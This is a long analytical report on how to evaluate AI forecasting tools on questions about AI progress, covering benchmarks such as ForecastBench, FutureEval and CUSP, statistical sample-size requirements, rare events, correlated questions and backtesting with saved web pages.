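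Even a significant difference would have been weak evidence about the long term. Everyone was forecasting the same five benchmarks, so more respondents would have made the comparison more precise without adding any outcomes. People can also agree about benchmarks and disagree about what they mean. Epoch contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Someone with Erdil's timelines may expect benchmark scores to rise just as quickly but think they have less to do with replacing human workers. Questions about how much real work AI systems do would better test that disagreement.

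The Forecasting Research Institute found much the same in the XPT. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was significant. So the most accurate forecasters weren't consistently more worried or less worried than the others.

The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A Yes would favour the experts by nine to one, whereas a No, which both groups thought far more likely, would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one.

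## How well do AI forecasters do on questions about AI?

By September 2026, the best AI forecasters were roughly as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions in general, but there is much less evidence about their accuracy on questions about AI. People underestimated most AI benchmark scores, so a tool that forecast those scores well would be useful even if it were mediocre on other subjects.

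### What the two main benchmarks contain

ForecastBench and Metaculus' FutureEval both use questions about events that haven't happened yet, but the questions differ. According to Dominus, each ForecastBench round had 500 yes-or-no questions as of August 2026. Half were "market" questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and RAND's forecasting site. Software generated the other half, the "dataset" questions, from series of numbers such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts.

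FutureEval has three parts: a leaderboard of major models, tournaments for bots from outside developers, and human forecasts for comparison (Metaculus, 2026). Metaculus' question writers write the questions, some of which have numerical or multiple-choice answers. Some questions are about AI. One from spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file for a share offering with the US regulator before 15 March.

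The benchmarks also differ in the help they give models. Metaculus' bots receive current news and combine five forecasts, while ForecastBench's baseline models get no news and make one forecast. ForecastBench shows most participants a recent market price, however. Dominus found that the baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, which is lower than the 70.9 they would have scored by submitting the price unchanged. A ministry's own questions about AI regulation will usually have no market price, so a good score on market questions could greatly overstate how well a tool would answer them.

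### Professionals against bots

Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is:

100 × ln(p_bots / p_professionals)

Each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. Zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the bots did worse. Metaculus (2026) gives these results in a synthesis of its research that it published in May:

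| Quarter | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. In the last of these quarters, all ten professionals outscored every bot on the 93 questions both groups answered.

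The apparent growth in the gap may not be real, because the intervals overlap and the questions changed. The two 2024 comparisons used only yes-or-no questions. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus reported that the bots scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, −23.2 on numerical questions and −32.9 on multiple-choice questions. The professionals also had two days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had two hours. This comparison is a fair way to find out whether a ministry should hire the professionals, but it doesn't isolate reasoning ability.

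In its May synthesis, Metaculus gave two projections of when AI would catch up with human forecasters. On FutureEval, the best model was about 16 points behind the professionals, and the gap would close around June 2027 if progress stayed linear. On ForecastBench, AI would match superforecasters in November 2026 if the trend that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) measured in October 2025 continued, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Metaculus warned that progress might not stay linear. The human score could also rise, because professionals use language models too.

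The professionals beat the bots again in the spring 2026 tournament, as Metaculus reported. Ten of them answered 99 of its 297 questions.

### Claims that AI has caught up

Some developers had claimed parity earlier. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several AI agents research a question separately, and a supervising agent then searches for facts that could settle their disagreements. A formula then moves the forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to give forecasts too close to 50%.

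On 498 ForecastBench questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the median superforecaster (lower is better). Alur and colleagues built a harder set from 322 markets on politics, economics, AI and technology, and had the system forecast each market at five dates. It scored 0.1258 on this set, worse than the market price's 0.1106. That score is an average across all the subjects, so it doesn't show how well the system did on AI questions.

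Both tests were backtests, and the researchers estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. They also ran a live test, but it covered only 64 markets and compared the system with market prices, not with superforecasters. Metaculus considered this the best of the parity claims it reviewed, but not conclusive.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published evidence from live questions in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. FRI tested the hypothesis that the leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't rule out a modest difference either. FRI concluded that they fit parity better than an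 AI lead.

The superforecasters in this comparison answered only once, in July 2024, and FRI adjusts statistically for the different questions that AI systems have answered since. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, and that the benchmark allowed almost none of this. The objection seems right, despite Good Judgment's commercial interest. The company also points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

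Comparing ForecastBench scores from different months can be misleading too. In April, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August, they trailed by 75.6 to 76.6. Dominus traced their entire 4.7-point drop to a change in the scale, since their forecasts hadn't changed. Cassi's newer system did have a slightly better underlying score, but the human score is based on only 57 resolved market questions.

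On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, an individual developer, built the winner in less than 150 hours. A year earlier, one of Metaculus' simple bots had come 37th of 551 in the summer cup, but it was also 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

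The cup's human entrants may not be the world's best forecasters, and its questions resolve within about four months. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches.

### Why the general results say little about AI

These headline scores combine AI with every other subject. A separate AI score from one tournament would be very imprecise. The interval for the second quarter of 2025 implies that head-to-head scores had a standard deviation of about 42 points across questions. If ten of the 93 questions had been about AI, the 95% interval for their average score would have been about 30 points either side. Metaculus would have to combine many seasons to get a useful figure, and the bots would change over that time.

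There is reason to expect AI to be an exception. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a commentator's account of conversations with FRI's experts, argues that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous math problems) that year.

The experts disagreed about the reason for the misses. Some thought they might amount to a single mistake. Others suspected that the usual method, starting from historical frequencies and adjusting them slightly, works worse for AI than reasoning from a general theory such as scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more computing power and data). Astral Codex Ten offers no data that could settle this. It does report that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress is an easy fix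 that fails, because the forecaster raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out what else would follow.

### Forecasting advances in AI research

A test called CUSP does separate AI from other sciences. As *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* explains, it has 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. The AI events come from 1,141 widely read papers and from records on benchmark leaderboards. There are four types of question:

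- Will a method achieve a particular result by a given date?
- Which of four technical approaches will produce the advance?
- In which month will the advance become public?
- What method could solve this problem? (A language model grades the answers.)

Six models answered these questions. On the multiple-choice questions about AI, they averaged 53.4%, well above the 25% they would get by guessing. They averaged 63.5% in biology and 48.1% in chemistry. AI was one of their better subjects for predicting dates, which were scored as e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months. The models averaged 0.481 on AI, about what a forecaster would get by being seven months wrong every time. They averaged 0.272 in biology, equivalent to being 13 months wrong every time.

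On the yes-or-no questions, the models were close to chance, and none got more than 52.6% right. The researchers made 57% of these questions by altering a real result so that the answer became No, but they gave original and altered questions equal weight when scoring the models. Always answering No would therefore get about 50% on that measure. The researchers instead compare the models with the 57% it would get without the weighting, which seems unfair. Some of the marking may also be wrong, because a claim that one paper doesn't support could be true in another.

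All six models also tended to predict dates that were too late, with median errors from 4 to 26 months. This isn't clear evidence that they underestimated progress, because CUSP's date questions cover only advances that had happened by March 2026. Leaving out advances that took longer or never happened would make even an unbiased forecaster look too pessimistic.

The researchers also gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence on 100 AI events. People did better on yes-or-no questions (73.0% against 52.5%), multiple-choice questions (67.0% against 40.0%) and dates (0.65 against 0.54). But these people took part after many of the events had happened. Although the researchers told them to skip anything they recognised, they could still use what they had learned about how AI research was going. GPT-4o was also an old model by then.

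CUSP has a separate "Time Capsule" of questions whose answers weren't yet available, including some on future benchmark scores. One question told models that the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6% in April 2026, and asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than every model had predicted. Unlike the main date questions, this one was asked without knowing whether the advance would happen, so it is better evidence of pessimism, but it is a single outcome. CUSP uses the Time Capsule to measure how far models agree and how confident they are, but not yet how accurate they are.

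### Predicting machine-learning experiments

An AI forecaster might also predict progress by judging which research ideas will work. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested this with much newer models in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, using eight machine-learning tasks from past public competitions, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. They began each task with a working program of middling quality.

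Three models then proposed changes to the program. The researchers asked for improvements half the time, and otherwise for plausible changes that would make the result worse. Each model wrote and ran the code for its own proposals. This produced 288 experiments, 269 of them usable. Five models then predicted each new score from the program, its original score and the proposed change.

R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the actual results explain, so guessing at random would give about zero:

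| Model | R² | Correct direction | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

Bansal and colleagues compared the models with chance but not with people. A slightly harder baseline for direction is to always predict a worse result. About 43% of the changes improved the score, so this baseline would have been right at most 57% of the time, and all five models did better.

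They also conclude from slopes below 1 that every model underestimated how much the changes would matter. The slope measures how much the prediction rises when the actual change is one unit larger, and it would be below 1 even for a forecaster that made the best possible use of incomplete information. For such a forecaster, the covariance between predictions and results equals the variance of the predictions, so the slope equals R². For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.49, but the slope was 0.61. Dividing R² by the slope gives the average actual change for each unit predicted, which was about 0.8 for Opus 5.5 and lower for the other models. If anything, the models predicted changes that were too large, so a research team using their predictions should shrink them.

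Performance varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Opus 5.5's score rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. Models did not appear to favour their own ideas, though this doesn't show whether they would favour their developer's products.

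Each experiment ran once, with a 15-minute limit, so chance affected some results, and nobody knows how well a perfect predictor could have done. The models may also have learned from public discussion of these old competitions. The results may not apply to large training runs, which cost far more and involve choices that companies keep secret.

Most earlier studies tested models on an easier task. According to Bansal and colleagues, models had to choose the better of two ideas or programs, and they did so more often than they would have by chance. Models given extra training on past outcomes did best on research ideas. In another study, records of earlier experiments improved predictions about code changes. A developer with thousands of private experiments might therefore build a much better predictor than outsiders could.

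### Three different skills

An AI forecaster could be good at one of these skills and poor at another:

| Skill | Example question | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating a score | When will a model reach 83% on OSWorld-Verified? | Plenty on economic and other data, very little on future AI scores |
| Judging an experiment | Will averaging two models reduce the error? | Good evidence on small tasks, none from large training runs |
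| Predicting companies and governments | Will a US state restrict new data centres? | General tournaments include such questions but combine them with other subjects |

The best AI systems are probably good at extrapolation. In July 2026, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions. FRI thinks these questions suit language models because answering them involves looking up a lot of data and working out historical frequencies. But extrapolating an inflation series is easier than forecasting a benchmark whose scores may jump with the next model release.

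Experiment results and benchmark scores are related, but testing whether a model can predict one can't replace testing whether it can predict the other. A model could predict the effect of a change to a small program without knowing how many such changes a company will try. It could also forecast a benchmark score from past scores without understanding any of the research behind them.

A ministry would usually care most about the last skill in the table. The AIs that did well in the Metaculus Cup faced at least one relevant question, on whether any US state or EU country would restrict data-centre development. Metaculus or FRI could learn more by tagging every question about an AI company or an AI law and publishing a combined score on those questions over several seasons. They should tag the questions before seeing the results, so nobody can choose a definition of "AI question" that favours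 a particular tool.

Policy advice also requires conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that in FRI's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. FRI's experts expected gradual improvement and were working on a new benchmark.

### Is old training data to blame?

A language model's training data usually have a cutoff months before its release. If AI progress speeds up after the cutoff, the model may expect it to continue at the old pace. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed.

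Old data seem to hurt forecasting in general. Metaculus cites a backtest called Daily Oracle, in which models' performance fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice questions over four years as their training data aged. Giving the models recent articles reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it. In a live test, removing web search from the AIA Forecaster made its Brier score 3.6 times as high.

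CUSP gives less support to this explanation. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023 and LLaMA 3.3's in December 2023, both before the first event in CUSP. On the same questions, GPT-4o's median date was 26 months too late and LLaMA 3.3's was four months too late. Because their data are nearly the same age, something else must explain most of that difference. These figures cover all the sciences, though, and the age of the data could matter more in AI, where a year makes more difference.

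Searching web pages from before the cut-off also helped GPT-5.4 only a little with dates. For events after its training data ended, this search raised its date score by 0.07, and unrestricted search raised it by another 0.44. The researchers call the 0.44 gain a forecasting gap, but much of it probably comes from pages that reveal the answer, so it shouldn't count as a failure of reasoning.

Human forecasters also underestimated AI benchmark scores, although they could read the latest news. In the OSWorld question, the models knew the current score and still expected slower progress. But old data might have affected the models' sense of the pace, because a single score doesn't show how fast scores have been rising.

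A tester could check this by giving the same model each benchmark question in three versions: with no recent scores, with only the latest score, and with a dated list of scores from the past two years. If the forecasts were too low in the first two versions but not in the third, supplying the list would fix the problem. If they were too low even with the list, the model would be misjudging progress for some other reason, and a better search engine probably wouldn't help.

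## Do AI questions resolve too slowly or too rarely to give useful feedback?

Any separate score for AI questions depends on a steady supply of outcomes, which even a large bank may not provide. The questions may resolve only after people have stopped using the tools that answered them, or the events may be so rare that almost every answer is No. Even if hundreds of questions resolve quickly, a single surprise about the pace of AI progress may decide most of them. Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved.

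### Questions that outlast the models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from over 50 benchmarks into one measure of how capable a language model is. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took the lead on this index between February 2024 and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead changes about seven times before a one-year question resolves.

A model can stay in use after it loses the lead, and Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. But developers also replace their own models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, then GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 by late April 2026. A ministry that always used the newest of these would have switched about every nine weeks.

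A score for the old model is still some evidence about its successor. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or only about two points in seven weeks. The old record is therefore probably a fair guide to general ability after one change of model. It is a poor guide after a year, because 14 points is about the difference between GPT-4o and o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models.

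However, a new version of a model can differ from the old one in more than general ability. It could be more capable and also give more weight to its developer's announcements. Asking the old model more questions can't show whether this has happened, just as adding general questions can't show exactly how well a tool does on AI questions.

Slow questions are more useful for testing something that lasts longer than a model, such as a research procedure that a forecasting company keeps when it replaces the model it uses. A tester could give the same questions to each new model with and without the procedure. If the procedure helps five models in a row, it will probably help the sixth. Testing the supplier as a whole makes sense when a ministry is signing a multi-year contract and will receive whatever the supplier builds next. It makes less sense if the supplier has just changed its model,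 prompts and search engine together. A ministry choosing between two models this month needs questions that resolve within weeks.

Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if AI gains transformative abilities in the late 2020s.

There is hardly any record of how accurate forecasts are on questions that take a decade to resolve. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for such evidence and found little he could learn from. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, such as one from 1964 that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Few forecasters had given probabilities. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in the best-known studies had gone back to check the results. Even the Good Judgment Project, which produced much of the evidence about superforecasters, mostly asked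 about events one to six months away.

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, mentions a more encouraging result, in which experts who forecast slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. But that score may not require much skill, since someone who answered 8% to every question would score 0.074 if the events happened 8% of the time. Sempere also worries that short-term practice teaches the wrong habits, because "things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for next month but may be bad advice for the next 20 years.

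A commenter on *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a discussion of Muehlhauser's article, objects that the question is too general because long-range forecasting is trivially possible in some cases and impossible in others. That seems right for AI too. Someone forecasting data-centre capacity two years ahead can count the sites already under construction, but there is nothing similar to count when forecasting the arrival of general AI.

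### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose two tools answer the same n questions, and the tester subtracts one tool's Brier score from the other's on each question. Let d be the true average difference and s the standard deviation of the differences across questions. Alur and colleagues compare forecasters this way, but point out that the method ignores noise from the language model itself, which may give a different probability if asked again.

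If the questions are independent, the average difference has a standard error of s/√n. Testers usually call a difference significant if two equally good tools would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The observed average then has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors away. So d has to equal 2.8 × s/√n, which gives:

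n = (2.8 × s / d)²

If s is 0.15 and d is 0.02, slightly less than the difference between superforecasters and the general public on ForecastBench, then n is 21², or 441.

The value of s is an assumption, but a formula that *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) derives for comparing an AI forecaster with a market price shows how it could arise. If an event's true probability is p and the tools forecast f and g, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2|f − g|√(p(1 − p)). Forecasts 15 points apart on an event with even odds give exactly 0.15. *Foresight Arena* needs only 348 questions because it tests whether the forecaster beats the market, not which of the two is better.

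Even 441 questions may be too few. When the two tools' forecasts are 15 points apart on events with even odds, an advantage of 0.02 means the better tool gives almost exactly the right probability every time. If it is instead 5 points too low and its rival is 10 points too high, its advantage falls to 0.0075, s is still 0.15, and the tester needs about 3,100 questions.

Published comparisons often use far fewer questions than this. These examples all assume that s is 0.15 unless the study gives its own figure:

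- The AIA Forecaster beat the median superforecaster by 0.0034 on 498 questions. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take about 15,000.
- *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) reports that five models had Brier scores between 0.207 and 0.218 on 100 questions. Separating the best from the worst would take about 1,500.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of whether AI systems' biases spread to human forecasters, had 179 questions and only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it observed. It estimates that about 500 questions would have been enough. But if the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample, as it usually does, the number is nearer 1,300.

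There are too few AI questions to meet these requirements easily. Open Philanthropy notes that, as of 2023, Metaculus had resolved 152 AI questions in total. LEAP asks five or six questions a month, so it would take almost seven years to ask 441. A typical model stays in the lead for seven weeks, and a bank would need to resolve nine questions a day to reach 441 in that time.

### Rare events

The events people most want warnings about are usually unlikely in any given year. Suppose a bank lists possible accidents, each with a true chance of 1%. Tool A forecasts 1% for each and tool B forecasts 3%. A ministry that believed B would expect three times as many accidents as one that believed A.

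A's expected advantage per question is 0.02², or 0.0004. The standard deviation is 2 × 0.02 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.004. With unrounded figures, the formula gives a requirement of about 780 independent questions. Only about eight of the 780 accidents would happen, so the result would depend on those eight. A bank that resolved 20 such questions a year would take 39 years to reach 780.

Until a rare event happens, the worst forecaster may have the best score. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic or other large catastrophe. If that chance is per year, a catastrophe would take 50 years to arrive on average. Until one happened, people who said roughly 0% would have a better record than people who correctly said 2%. After 20 years, there would still be a two-in-three chance that the people who said roughly 0% were ahead.

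Mixing rare events with ordinary ones doesn't help much, because the ordinary ones dominate the average score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 questions, half about events with even odds and half about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicted every rare event perfectly but answered 50% on the others would score 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster that gave every rare event a 5% chance but improved its score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 would score about 0.10. A ministry that wanted warnings of rare events would therefore choose the wrong forecaster if it relied on the average score.

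Paleka and colleagues recommend also reporting the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. This score penalizes a tool very heavily for calling something almost impossible that then happens. But it doesn't shorten the wait in the example of 1% and 3%, where the same calculation gives about 1,140 questions.

### One driver behind many questions

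A tester could avoid a long wait by asking 441 short-term questions at the same time. But the formula assumes that the questions are independent, and many AI questions depend on the overall pace of AI progress. A tool that forecasts faster progress than its rival will tend to beat it on most of these questions or lose on most of them.

Let r be the average correlation between the score differences on any two questions. Each question then shares some of its luck with the n − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent questions that would carry as much evidence, is:

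n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 200 questions and a correlation (r) of only 0.05, the effective sample size is 200/10.95, or about 18. Writing more questions hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r, which is 20 here. Even with unlimited questions, the tester could reliably detect only differences of about 0.09 or more.

A modest shared influence on the questions can produce a correlation of 0.05. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each question has a 61% chance of resolving Yes if progress is fast and 39% if it is slow. The outcomes then have a correlation of about 0.05. If one tool's forecasts are always higher than the other's by the same amount, the differences in their scores also have a correlation of about 0.05.

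The figure for AI questions could be higher or lower. If two tools expect the same pace of progress and disagree for unrelated reasons, much of the luck they share cancels out when they are compared. But people's views about the pace seem to affect many of their forecasts at once. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found this among respondents to the AI Digest survey.

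Dependence between questions can also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe someone in 2024 forecasting American politics in 2025. A gambler would assume that one party will win the election and adjust every forecast to match, instead of allowing for either result as an honest forecaster would. This gives a high chance of a very good score and a high chance of a terrible one. If a tester compares many tools, a lucky gambler may well come first. The equivalent on AI questions would be a tool that treats fast progress as certain.

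Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event affects every result. If the correlation is 0.05 within each period and zero between periods, spreading 200 questions over four periods raises the effective sample size from 18 to 58. But this takes longer, and one trend in AI progress could easily last through all four.

### What a short record can still show

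A sceptic could argue that by the time 441 independent AI questions have resolved, nobody will be using either tool, and the most important events still won't have happened. This is a strong argument against trying to rank the tools precisely, but a weaker one against testing them at all.

A ministry that has to choose between two tools can use a result that isn't statistically significant. Suppose it tests them on 60 independent questions about events with even odds, and one tool gives exactly the right probabilities while the other is off by 15 percentage points. The better tool has an 88% chance of being ahead, although the chance that the difference will be significant is only 21%. If the questions have a correlation of 0.05, the better tool's chance of being ahead falls to 72%. If the two tools cost about the same, choosing the one that is ahead is still much better than choosing at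 random.

Large differences also show up sooner. This table assumes events with even odds and a better tool that is exactly right:

| Weaker tool's error | Difference in Brier score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.01 | 784 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 196 |
| 30 points | 0.09 | 87 |
| 40 points | 0.16 | 49 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov are more optimistic, estimating that 14 questions are enough to detect a score difference of 0.10. But they keep the forecasts 15 percentage points apart, and the scores of such forecasts can differ by 0.10 only if both forecasts are far from the truth. They also recommend at least 140 resolved predictions before drawing conclusions about a ranking, which seems more sensible.

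Numerical questions provide more information than yes-or-no questions. Suppose a benchmark score will follow a bell curve centered on 70, with a standard deviation of 10. One tool correctly expects 70 and another expects 75. If the question is whether the score will exceed 70, the first tool gives 50% and the second gives 69%, and a tester needs about 214 such questions to tell the tools apart. If the tester instead asks for the score and measures the squared error of each tool's central estimate, 125 questions are enough. Each numerical question is therefore worth about 1.7 yes-or-no questions in this example, but asking for numbers does not reduce the dependence between questions.

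Some failures are obvious without a large sample. If a tool gives 99% to ten unrelated events and two of them don't happen, the tool is almost certainly overconfident, because if 99% were accurate, two or more would fail to happen less than once in 200 tries. A reader can find other errors before any question resolves, such as a forecast that relies on a repealed law, or a higher probability for an event by June than for the same event by December. These checks can quickly eliminate a bad tool, but they can't show which of two good tools is better.

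AI also produced far more events in 2026 than were available to the older question banks. Developers released models every few weeks, paused training and disclosed several security breaches. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch began tracking nine more benchmarks in one month and another 13 by early July. Forecasts of an event become easier to test as the event becomes more common. If a certain type of breach has a 30% chance of occurring each quarter, it takes about 165 independent questions to distinguish a tool that forecasts 30% from one that forecasts 10%, compared with 780 to distinguish forecasts of 1% and 3%.

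But 22 new benchmarks don't provide 22 independent tests, since the same few companies' models will set most of the records. A busy year mainly solves the problem of slow resolution. It helps with rarity only for the events that became more common, and it may make outcomes less independent if one burst of progress causes most of the news.

### Which subjects give feedback within months

The answer varies within each subject as well as between subjects:

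| Subject | Can give feedback within months | Too slow or too rare |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chip makers' quarterly revenue; new data-centre capacity | The size of training runs that developers keep secret |
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores; performance of newly released models | Whether AI can replace most workers |
| Company conduct | Release dates; whether promised reports appear on time | Whether a company gives up a profitable model because of a serious danger |
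| Regulation | Committee votes; published drafts; changes to deadlines | First fines; court rulings; whether a law reduces harm |
| Incidents | Confirmed reports of fairly common breaches | Catastrophes; loss of control |

AI capabilities can supply the most questions, but the answers to these questions are also the most likely to depend on the same underlying cause. A tester could use them to find out fairly quickly whether a tool is badly wrong about the current pace of progress. They are much less suitable for determining which of two tools is better when both agree about that pace.

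Routine questions about companies and governments take more work to write, but each may add more evidence. A committee vote in Brussels and the date of a safety report from San Francisco depend on different people and are largely unrelated. If the correlation between such questions were only 0.01, 100 of them would provide as much evidence as about 50 independent questions, compared with 18 for the 200 questions with a correlation of 0.05. A tester limited to a few hundred questions should probably include a larger share of these than existing collections do.

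Forecasts of incidents are the hardest to score. Companies disclose some breaches late, so within a quarter a tester can score only forecasts of *confirmed* breaches. For catastrophes, no realistic number of questions would show whether one tool's 1% is better than another's 3%. A ministry would have to judge those forecasts by their reasoning, or by how well the tool predicts the smaller failures that might come first.

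## Can questions about past AI events replace waiting?

A tester who can't wait for hundreds of AI questions to resolve could run a backtest, in which the tool forecasts past events as though they hadn't happened yet. Suppose a ministry wants to know in December 2026 how well a tool predicts AI regulation. It could proceed like this:

1. Pick a date, such as 1 March 2026, and a question that was open then: will an EU law postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect by 2 August?
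2. Collect copies of web pages that somebody saved on or before 1 March.
3. Check that the tool's underlying model has no training data from after 1 March.
4. Tell the tool that it is 1 March, let it search only the saved pages, and record its probability.
5. Score the forecast. The law took effect on 27 July, so the answer is Yes and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16.

FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that one run over 1,907 past questions costs about $2,000 and produces results within hours. Because the questions and documents stay the same, the company can change one part of a tool and measure the effect. GPT-5.5's score improved by 0.009 when it ran in its vendor's agent software instead of FutureSearch's, but the run cost about four times as much. A similar swap made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort. These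 effects would be hard to measure in a live tournament, because the news and the questions change every season.

### Bench to the Future

The 1,907 questions belong to the third edition of FutureSearch's own benchmark. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) introduced the first edition in *Bench to the Future*. It had 299 questions, each with tens of thousands of saved web pages. They reported that it could produce results comparable to live forecasts on open questions.

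*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, BTF-2. It uses 1,417 of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues' software wrote in October 2025, all of which resolved by the end of that year. The questions come with an average of about 10,100 saved pages each. About 23% of them concern regulation and policy, and other large groups cover the US government, the economy, conflicts and court cases. The paper does not list AI as one of the groups.

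Four AI agents first did their own research in the saved pages. The researchers then gave the same four models a fixed set of research notes and no search engine. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Model | Own research | Fixed notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

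According to FutureSearch, 27.3% of the questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster who gave 27.3% every time would have scored about 0.198. All four models did better than that. Opus led, but Gemini overtook it when both had the same notes, so Opus's lead seems to have come from finding better information. For a ministry that plans to supply its own documents, the best tool may therefore not be the one at the top of the leaderboard.

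Liptay and colleagues write that BTF-2 can detect a difference of 0.004 between two forecasters. That looks optimistic for most comparisons. The 95% interval for Opus's lead over Gemini is 0.002 to 0.021, or about ±0.01, and the narrowest interval they report is about ±0.0045.

Expert human forecasters also reviewed 130 of Opus's worst forecasts and found serious errors of reasoning in 24 of them. Many of these errors involved misjudging what leaders wanted or whether they would do what they had announced. For example, Opus gave a 72% chance that a Nigerian lecturers' union would call a new strike, largely because its president had said the next stage would be "total". The union had also said it would meet first to decide, and no new strike followed. A stronger system built by FutureSearch gave 30%. A tool with this weakness might also do poorly on questions about whether an AI company will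 launch a model when it says it will, though BTF-2 doesn't test that.

Offline agents in BTF-2 scored better than earlier agents that had used the live web, and Liptay and colleagues take this as support for their method. But newer models or leakage would produce the same result.

### Outcomes in the training data

A model's training data may include the outcome. The data for a model trained in early 2026 probably includes the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, which was 80.9%. If a tester asks the model to forecast that score as if it were January 2025, it can benefit from the data without quoting the number. It may give more weight to arguments for 80% than to arguments for 88%, the median forecast in AI Digest's survey.

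Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work very well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 201 questions that resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and up to 276 that resolved after the latest. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. A model that did so should have scored about the same on both sets, because Metaculus forecasters had found them almost equally hard (0.232 and 0.243).

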